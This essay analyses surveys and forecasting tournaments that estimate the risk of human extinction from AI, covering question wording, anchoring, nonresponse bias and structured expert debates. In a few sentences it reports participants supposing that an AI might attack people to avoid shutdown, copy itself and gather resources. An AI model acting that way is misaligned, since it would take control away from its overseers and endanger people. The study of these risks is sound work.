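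The grammar of the question may also have led some people to take the inability to control AI as given and estimate only how likely extinction would then be. Their answers should be higher, even if their reasoning was sound. The numbers alone don't show whether a respondent misjudged the probability or read the sentence differently. Asking a few dozen people to explain their answers would help.

The doubled median exaggerates how much the answers differed, though. People like round numbers, and hardly anyone answered between 5% and 10%. The median is 5% when 47% of a group answers 10% or more, and 10% when 51% does, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double it. The whole spread of answers is much more informative than the median.

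Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean surprisingly little, from 16.2% to 14.4%. Perhaps researchers think that nearly 90% of the danger falls within the next century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the deadline.

In a fourth question, AI Impacts asked everyone to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. This is odd because assuming very powerful AI should, if anything, raise the risk. The number of options may explain it. People with no idea of the answer might start from an even split, which is 50% when the question is whether something will happen and 20% each when there are five outcomes. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence.

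The order of questions can also affect the answers. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether their country should let in reporters from Communist countries, and 36% said yes. The figure was 73% when they first asked whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. In the AI Impacts survey, the extinction question came near the end, after everybody had given a number for "extremely bad" outcomes, and some people may have repeated that number. AI Impacts did ask half of the respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before anything mentioned extinction.

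Wording had an even larger effect on the forecasts of when AI would match people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be 69 years later. The format of the task question also mattered. People who had to name the year when the chance would reach 50% said it was 17 years away on average, while the answers of people who had to give probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away. An extinction forecast that starts from such a date therefore also depends on how the question was asked.

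### Percentages and odds

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates for a 2022 tournament on existential risks, which also included superforecasters and experts. The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. They then asked respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X".

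| Event before 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the typical respondent in the follow-up thought human extinction by AI a hundred times less likely than being killed by lightning.

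The most likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or started from. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median answer was 25%, and when it stopped at 65, the median was 45%. A scale from 0 to 100 also provides anchors. Most percentages that people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who feels that extinction is very unlikely but possible picks a small number from that range, such as 2. People associate "one in X" with lotteries, so the same person might answer "one in a million" in that format.

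The examples would have shifted answers in the same direction, because they included chances as small as 1 in 10 million. The researchers changed the examples and the format together, so their result doesn't show which mattered more. Randomly assigning people to four groups, using each format with and without the examples, would separate the two effects. It would also help to include a fifth group that saw only common events, such as rolling a five with a die, before answering in odds.

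The answer changed by a factor of 600,000 between the percentage scale and the odds scale, which suggests that most of these people had a vague feeling and no particular probability in mind. If so, the number they gave depended on the scale, and the low figure is not what they really believe.

Researchers dispute how far this applies to AI researchers. AI Impacts argues that it probably matters little. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would presumably enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. And if 5% means almost nothing, it is unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. AI Impacts also knew of only one observation of such a huge effect.

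The argument about rounding assumes that a researcher starts with a tiny probability and then has to fit it onto the scale. If anchoring is the problem, the researcher started with only a feeling and chose 5% because it looked like a low number. The argument from the other answers is stronger. If everyone who answered 5% or less to the broad question really meant zero, the median would drop to zero, but the mean would fall only from 16.2% to no lower than 13.5%, because most of it comes from people who gave high answers. The mean would come close to zero only if the scale had also misled the people who answered 30% or 50%.

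Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers have quantitative training, and that those who had thought more about the issue gave somewhat higher answers to the extinction questions, with a median of 9% compared with 5% for those who had thought little. If experience with small probabilities brought estimates down, the opposite should have happened. However, as in Field's survey, the worry may have come first, and much of what people read about AI risk contains other people's percentages. (The paper's figures on long-run outcomes are less helpful here. One table has 71% of those who had thought a lot giving more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, while another puts the median for people who had thought more at 5%. Both can't be right if they describe the same people.)

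Experts who already hold a view are probably harder to move than the public, and trained forecasters are used to very small numbers. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by AI, so the percentage format didn't stop them from going below 1%. But even a much weaker effect would matter. The AI experts' median was 3%, and if changing the format moved it only a third as far as it moved the public's, measured in powers of ten, it would fall to about 0.03%. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would cost little, and we would learn more from it than from further argument about what they meant by 5%.

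### The biggest worry and the size of a risk

In the summer of 2024, the University College London team asked AI researchers a question with no answer scale, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. This question received 3,718 written answers, which a researcher sorted by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers (about 126). Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

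How the answers were sorted affects the comparison with AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, whereas the AI Impacts question covers disempowerment and one version is about control. The three categories add up to 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Some people who worried about malicious use may also have been thinking of something like an engineered pandemic.

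The 3% is still compatible with the 5% median, because the London team asked people which worry was greatest, while AI Impacts asked how likely one particular outcome was. A researcher who gives a 5% chance to human extinction and a 95% chance to AI-generated lies damaging the next election may well name the lies as their greatest worry. If every researcher answered this way, the median probability of extinction would be 5%, but nobody would name it as their main concern.

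AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities when they rated a list of eleven worrying scenarios. Eighty-six percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the number of people who called for extreme concern. The London team asks in the title of its article for Responsible AI UK whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, and answers, "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because people can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest concern.

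The combination is still puzzling. A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and someone who meant the figure literally might be expected to mention that risk first. People may worry more about near and vivid dangers than about large ones. Or they may hold the 5% figure loosely, as the experiment with odds would suggest. The two teams surveyed different samples, so their results can't settle this, but asking the same people both questions might.

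O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for the probability at all. They think the question treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. An open question doesn't suggest extinction to people who would never have raised it, but the answers don't show how seriously people take the dangers they didn't write down.

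### When people forecast each other's answers

A question can also produce a number that looks like a probability but isn't. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly panel of more than 300 AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer by itself. The institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance.

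The institute asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. It presumably did this because somebody has to decide which scenario came true, and no official statistic will settle it. But this means the experts' answers were expected vote shares, not probabilities that each scenario would come true. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

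To see how much this matters, let p be one expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose the expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it happened, and that 10% would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share is then

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

An answer of 23% means that p is about 16%. If the expert expects a less reliable panel, in which 80% choose the scenario if it happens and 20% choose it if it doesn't, the same answer means that p is 5%. Only an expert who expects every panel member to be right can use the vote share as a probability.

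A second, smaller problem was that the closest of three descriptions may still be a poor match, so panelists could choose the rapid scenario in a world where AI had cured nothing. After readers pointed out both problems in November 2025, the institute corrected its report, which now describes the result as the average expert's prediction of how many panelists will choose each scenario.

### Complaints about bias

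Some researchers thought that AI Impacts had slanted its survey toward alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and required people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything. He is right that this assumption can matter. In the London survey, 5% of respondents who thought human-level AI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. But only the question about five outcomes contains the assumption. The three extinction questions refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so respondents could account for the chance that such machines are never built.

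Dietterich also doubted that respondents had done any careful analysis. This is hard to dispute, since they took a median of about 16 minutes to complete the entire survey. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, accepts that the answers are rough guesses but argues that they were worth collecting because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in the survey and complained that its questions included no mechanism for extinction. But a more detailed scenario might have made the survey look more alarmist, since the version of the question that mentioned loss of control got higher estimates.

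Critics also objected that Open Philanthropy and other supporters of work on AI risk paid for the survey. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. That answers a charge of deliberate distortion, but funders can still influence a field by choosing which questions researchers are paid to ask. AI Impacts has at least published its questions and anonymized data, so critics can test the wording.

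The most serious complaint is about the 85% of invited researchers who didn't answer. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unworried researchers had ignored the survey and would have answered differently. A modest difference in response rates would be enough to change the headline result. On the question about five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to take part as the others, only half of all those invited would share it, and any larger difference would put the median for everyone invited below 5%.

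Grace and colleagues looked for such an imbalance by comparing 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, had guessed that busy senior people would be missing. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, but their answers were much like everyone else's. People who had spent 20 years or more in their field were less worried, and 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts hadn't invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences. Public records on the people it did invite can't correct for that omission.

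Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have joined because of strong views on extinction. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what nonrespondents think than comparisons of job titles and citations, which don't show people's views. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey.

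Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%. This worst case is improbable because extinction first came up on the third page, and many of them had probably left by then. A large bias seems unlikely, but a modest one is possible and could be enough to move the median below 5%. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

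### A checklist and a rewritten question

Most of these problems are easy to avoid, or at least to measure. The following points are worth checking before sending out a question about extinction.

- Could someone tell whether the outcome had happened? Ask about extinction and disempowerment separately.
- Is there a date? "Ever" and "within 100 years" are different questions, even if respondents treat them alike.
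- Does the question assume that some technology will exist? If so, ask for the probability of that too.
- Does it name one cause? Ask about the whole risk first and then divide it up.
- Can people comfortably answer below 1%? Show each answer both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and let them revise it.
- Do any examples cover the full range, from common events to very rare ones? Give a random group no examples at all.
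- Does it ask what will happen, or what other people will say happened?
- Have a few people thought aloud while answering it? AI Impacts does this, and it is a good way to catch a sentence with two meanings.
- Will you vary the wording and order at random, and publish the full spread of answers to every version?
- Is there money left to pursue a random sample of those who don't reply?

The AI Impacts version about control fails several of these tests. It has no date, combines extinction with disempowerment, names a single cause and can be read as taking the loss of control for granted. It could become three questions:

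1. How likely is it that no human being will be alive on January 1, 2101?
2. Suppose that nobody is. How likely is it that people would still have been alive if no one had built AI more capable than the systems of December 2026?
3. Suppose that such AI did make the difference. How likely is it that the AI systems were acting against the wishes of everyone who built or operated them?

Someone who answers 4%, 75% and 60% gives a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI (0.04 × 0.75) and a 1.8% chance of extinction through loss of control (0.03 × 0.60). Because the second figure is calculated as a share of the first, it can no longer exceed it. Disempowerment needs its own question about a world in which people are alive on that date but can't take back power from AI systems.

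The new version can make the total too low because it multiplies several cautious answers, as can happen with Carlsmith's premises. A random group should therefore estimate the 3% directly, so that the researchers can see how much the two methods' results differ.

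## Having experts who disagree exchange arguments

AI Impacts' survey respondents answered quickly and without seeing one another's answers. In structured elicitation, organizers ask for reasons along with probabilities, show participants what others answered and why, let them revise, and sometimes pay them for being accurate or for helping others. If AI experts and skilled forecasters disagree because each group knows things the other doesn't, exchanging arguments this way should bring their estimates closer together. Researchers have tried it with several groups since 2022, and most of the disagreement about AI has remained.

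### A tournament in four stages

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people predict events a few months or years away and improve by seeing how they did. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to work around both problems in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and most of the others studied nuclear war, disease or climate change.

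Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), a podcast interview. It had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organizers merged these teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with one another, and asked for revisions again.
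4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Every participant answered the questions about extinction and global catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. The institute spent about six months on definitions, and its definition of a catastrophe caused by AI was about three pages long. "Extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000, which is slightly broader than everyone dying. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

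Karger calls the experts a convenience sample because they were people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report quoted in a reader comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups therefore differed in their ties to effective altruism as well as in their skills.

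### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

For the shorter-term questions, the institute paid people according to a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score is a common example. It charges a forecaster the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Someone who believes p but reports q expects a penalty of

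p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q equals p.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy works poorly for small probabilities. If a forecaster believes 3% and reports 0.38%, the extra expected penalty is only about 0.0007 of the maximum, or 69 cents if the maximum is $1,000. A prize due in 2100 also motivates hardly anyone.

For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the institute rewarded them for the accuracy of those predictions. Some evidence suggests this makes people forecast more carefully. In an earlier experiment, Karger and colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One received no reward for accuracy, one earned money for forecasts close to the truth, and one earned money for forecasts close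 to those of a group of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. But the questions concerned the near future, where superforecasters have a good record, and nobody knows whether predicting their views on the year 2100 makes forecasts more accurate.

Participants who scored well on these predictions also gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small group who have talked a lot about forecasting with one another,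 so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with other superforecasters.

Hadshar describes the results as the first incentivized public forecasts of existential risk from AI by superforecasters. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the published figures are mainly the participants' own beliefs, which carried no reward for accuracy on long-run questions such as extinction. Participants did have a reason to argue well, because teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

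### Similar facts, different forecasts

The table gives the final medians for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

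The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is eight times as high. Dividing extinction by catastrophe gives about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This is only a rough guide, because a ratio of medians can differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about how often such a disaster would kill nearly everyone.

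The experts were more pessimistic about events that have never happened, but where there was a long record, both groups extrapolated from it and got similar answers. Both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. They also made similar forecasts about global warming, as Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

Superforecasters estimated a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, which was higher than their estimate for AI. They put the chance of nuclear weapons causing extinction at 0.074%, much lower than for AI. RAND's researchers later reached a similar view of nuclear war. Alexander suggests that AI seemed more likely to cause extinction because it could deliberately hunt survivors.

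The teams' written arguments raised many of the same points. Doubters stressed the logistical difficulty of killing everyone and thought an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places. Some expected it to look for resources in space instead. Other participants replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, that it would need to succeed only once, or that several AIs might fight over resources and kill people as a side effect. Participants also disagreed about whether governments and companies would let AI run critical systems. Some thought the danger would be too obvious for them to allow it, while others thought the savings would be too large to refuse.

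### Four months with little movement

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The gap then shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their median. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly, which by itself would have widened the gap.

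Some of the change in the experts' forecasts may have come from people dropping out rather than changing their minds. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Suppose five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, a median of 6%. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls to 3% even though nobody has changed their forecast. Karger accepts that dropout is a big problem for measuring changes in belief, but thinks it had little effect on the final figures, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds and those who left probably wouldn't have either.

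Participants gave practical explanations for the stalemate. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question. Another, who had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed both people's minds, had wanted to set up calls. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought the organizers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. McCluskey's main success, according to a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten, was with someone who believed that AI could not understand causality. Pointing this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work made the problem look solvable, but the person probably had other objections that never came up. McCluskey, who could see only part of the tournament, also noticed no experts there with substantial knowledge of machine learning.

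Some exchanges contained no argument that could have changed anyone's mind. Karger remembers experts who based their forecasts on the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. Other exchanges were very good. Karger would now ask fewer questions, choose experts from a defined population and give the debates more structure.

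*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the journal version of the study by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, suggests a different explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. They did so more freely, it suggests, on distant questions, where they did not risk being embarrassed by the result. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The theoretical case for discussion assumes no such bias. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people cannot go on disagreeing if they reason perfectly, start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates.

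That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the believers expected the danger to arrive late. Aumann's theorem also requires people to start from the same probabilities, and these participants may not have. Someone who has always thought the world fragile and someone who has always thought it resilient can hear the same arguments, reason well and still disagree. Participants who gave higher risks for AI did tend to give higher risks for nuclear war and disease too. The groups' near-term forecasts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all (the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

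If the superforecasters doubted that powerful AI would come soon, that would explain only a small part of their disagreement with the AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, the institute told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction among the same people in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which left a sixfold gap between the groups.

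But the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, also differed in asking for the probability of human extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it. Respondents may have inferred that from the context. If they took the question literally, we can learn very little from the increase, because 1% and 6% are exactly the medians that superforecasters and experts had given in the tournament for extinction from any cause. Asking about extinction caused by AI both with and without the assumption, in the same survey, would have avoided this problem.

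### Looking for a question that would change minds

The institute next ran a smaller and more focused project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and summarized each other's positions. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

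The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined more narrowly than usual. It counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition excluded a permanent takeover by AI systems that left billions of people alive in a rich economy.

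The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate may not have caused the five-point drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both sides could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement.

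Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger question. Participants proposed dozens of events that might happen by 2030. For each one, they estimated its probability and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if it happened and if it didn't. To illustrate a fairly useful crux, the institute describes a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. This person would lower their risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two estimates average 25%, as consistency requires.

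A question that would move each person does not necessarily bring two people together. Let a and b be their current estimates, and q the probability that the answer turns out to be yes. They will move to a₁ and b₁ after a yes, and to a₀ and b₀ after a no. If they agree on q, the gap they should expect afterward is

q(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q)(a₀ − b₀) = a − b,

exactly the gap they have now. Any convergence after one answer is balanced by divergence after the other. So two consistent people can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about what the answer will be, and one of them is in for a surprise.

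The best crux for closing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Without one, concerned participants would worry less, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. The institute calculated that learning the answer should reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

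The two sides mostly had different cruxes. Concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would progress and whether major powers would go to war, which might start a race to build AI. Skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Skeptics seldom found theoretical arguments persuasive but said real demonstrations would shift their views. Common subjects of public debate, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were weak cruxes. One of the more informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030.

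The 5% figure is for one question at a time, but many questions will have resolved by 2030. Several surprises in the same direction might change people's views much more than the single-question figures suggest. Asking about every combination is impossible, since 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers. Karger also points out that nobody has good data on whether people can predict their own changes of mind.

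### What they disagreed about beyond 2030

Both groups expected powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, to exist by 2100. The skeptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do this, or that many less common tasks would still require people.

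They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different ways of reasoning. Skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived.

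The groups' forecasts looked much closer over the next thousand years. Skeptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, concluded that the skeptics mainly expected things to take longer to go wrong. Timing is part of the explanation, but the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, including a halving of the population and average well-being below 4 out of 10. If the 30% risk were spread at a constant rate over the thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be 2.7%, over 20 times the skeptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe. So the skeptics must either have expected most of the danger after 2100 or have been thinking largely of outcomes that humanity survives. Asking them about extinction alone over a thousand years would distinguish between these explanations.

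### The Delphi study and its threshold

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, replaces debate with several rounds of anonymous answers. Anonymity makes it less embarrassing to change one's mind and harder to defer to a famous name. For Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the reasons people had given, and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

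For each risk in their own area of expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome, assuming organizations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to about 12% assuming people took practical, cost-effective precautions.

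These figures are much higher than the tournament's, but they cover much smaller harms: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A million people are about one eight-thousandth of humanity. The tournament defined a global catastrophe as at least 800 times as many deaths, and the AI experts there gave it only a 0.35% chance by 2030. The financial threshold is even further from extinction. Hurricane Katrina caused well over $100 billion in losses and killed fewer than 2,000 people, and a cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. An expert who gives such losses a 20% chance may still think extinction is practically impossible.

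Adding the 18 risks together would also be a mistake, because some of them overlap. For example, an AI that helps terrorists make a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried, and that having experts rate only their own field may add to this. The experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the method exposed such disagreements without resolving them. The remaining disagreements are still useful to a forecaster, because several rounds of feedback should have cleared up some misreadings of the question.

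### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

If people disagree about how fast AI will improve, a forecaster can ask them all to assume the same speed. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the survey wave of May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked the panel about a global catastrophe caused by AI under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

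| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress.

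A reader can combine these answers with their own probability for each scenario. Someone who gives 80% to rapid progress and 20% to slow gets 8.4% by 2100 (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%), while someone with the reverse weights gets 3.6%. This leaves out the intermediate cases, but it shows that people who accept the panel's conditional estimates can't end up very far apart, whatever they think about timelines. If one person says 0.1% and another says 50%, they must disagree about something besides the speed of progress before 2030.

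The table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold, because some of the extra risk under rapid progress may come from things that would probably accompany it, such as heavy investment, fierce competition or weak regulation. To estimate the effect of a slowdown, the institute would have to ask about a specific policy and how it would work.

The scenarios also stop in 2030, and people who imagine slow progress until then may expect very different things over the following 70 years. The figures, none of which is a probability of extinction, still depend on who is asked. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 without assuming rapid progress, which is higher than the 2026 panel's estimate assuming rapid progress. The panel may have had less worried members, or experts may have become less worried.

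### What a change of mind is worth

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spent 13 minutes presenting the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a poll both before and after the event.

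The poll used AI Impacts' question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range after it. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move by whole ranges, which makes the change look larger than it was. The estimated mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it, and 54 kept it the same. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its initial median was already about ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%.

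Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. Ten people are too few to support strong conclusions, and the simplest explanation is that the experts had heard the arguments before.

Of the 35 people whose opinions moved, 29 went up. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this overall shift, comparing the hypothesis that people who moved tended to go up with the hypothesis that either direction was equally likely. The ratio is very good evidence that opinions rose, but not that they became more accurate, so it would be a serious mistake to multiply one's odds of extinction by it.

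A skilled speaker arguing for one side will make a convincing case whether or not the danger is real. Listeners who know this in advance should discount what they hear, and a crowd that did so perfectly would not predictably move toward the speaker's view. Listeners can still reasonably change their minds if they learn something new, such as a fact they can check. But many of those who moved also became more confident, and a merely fluent argument can have that effect as well as a sound one.

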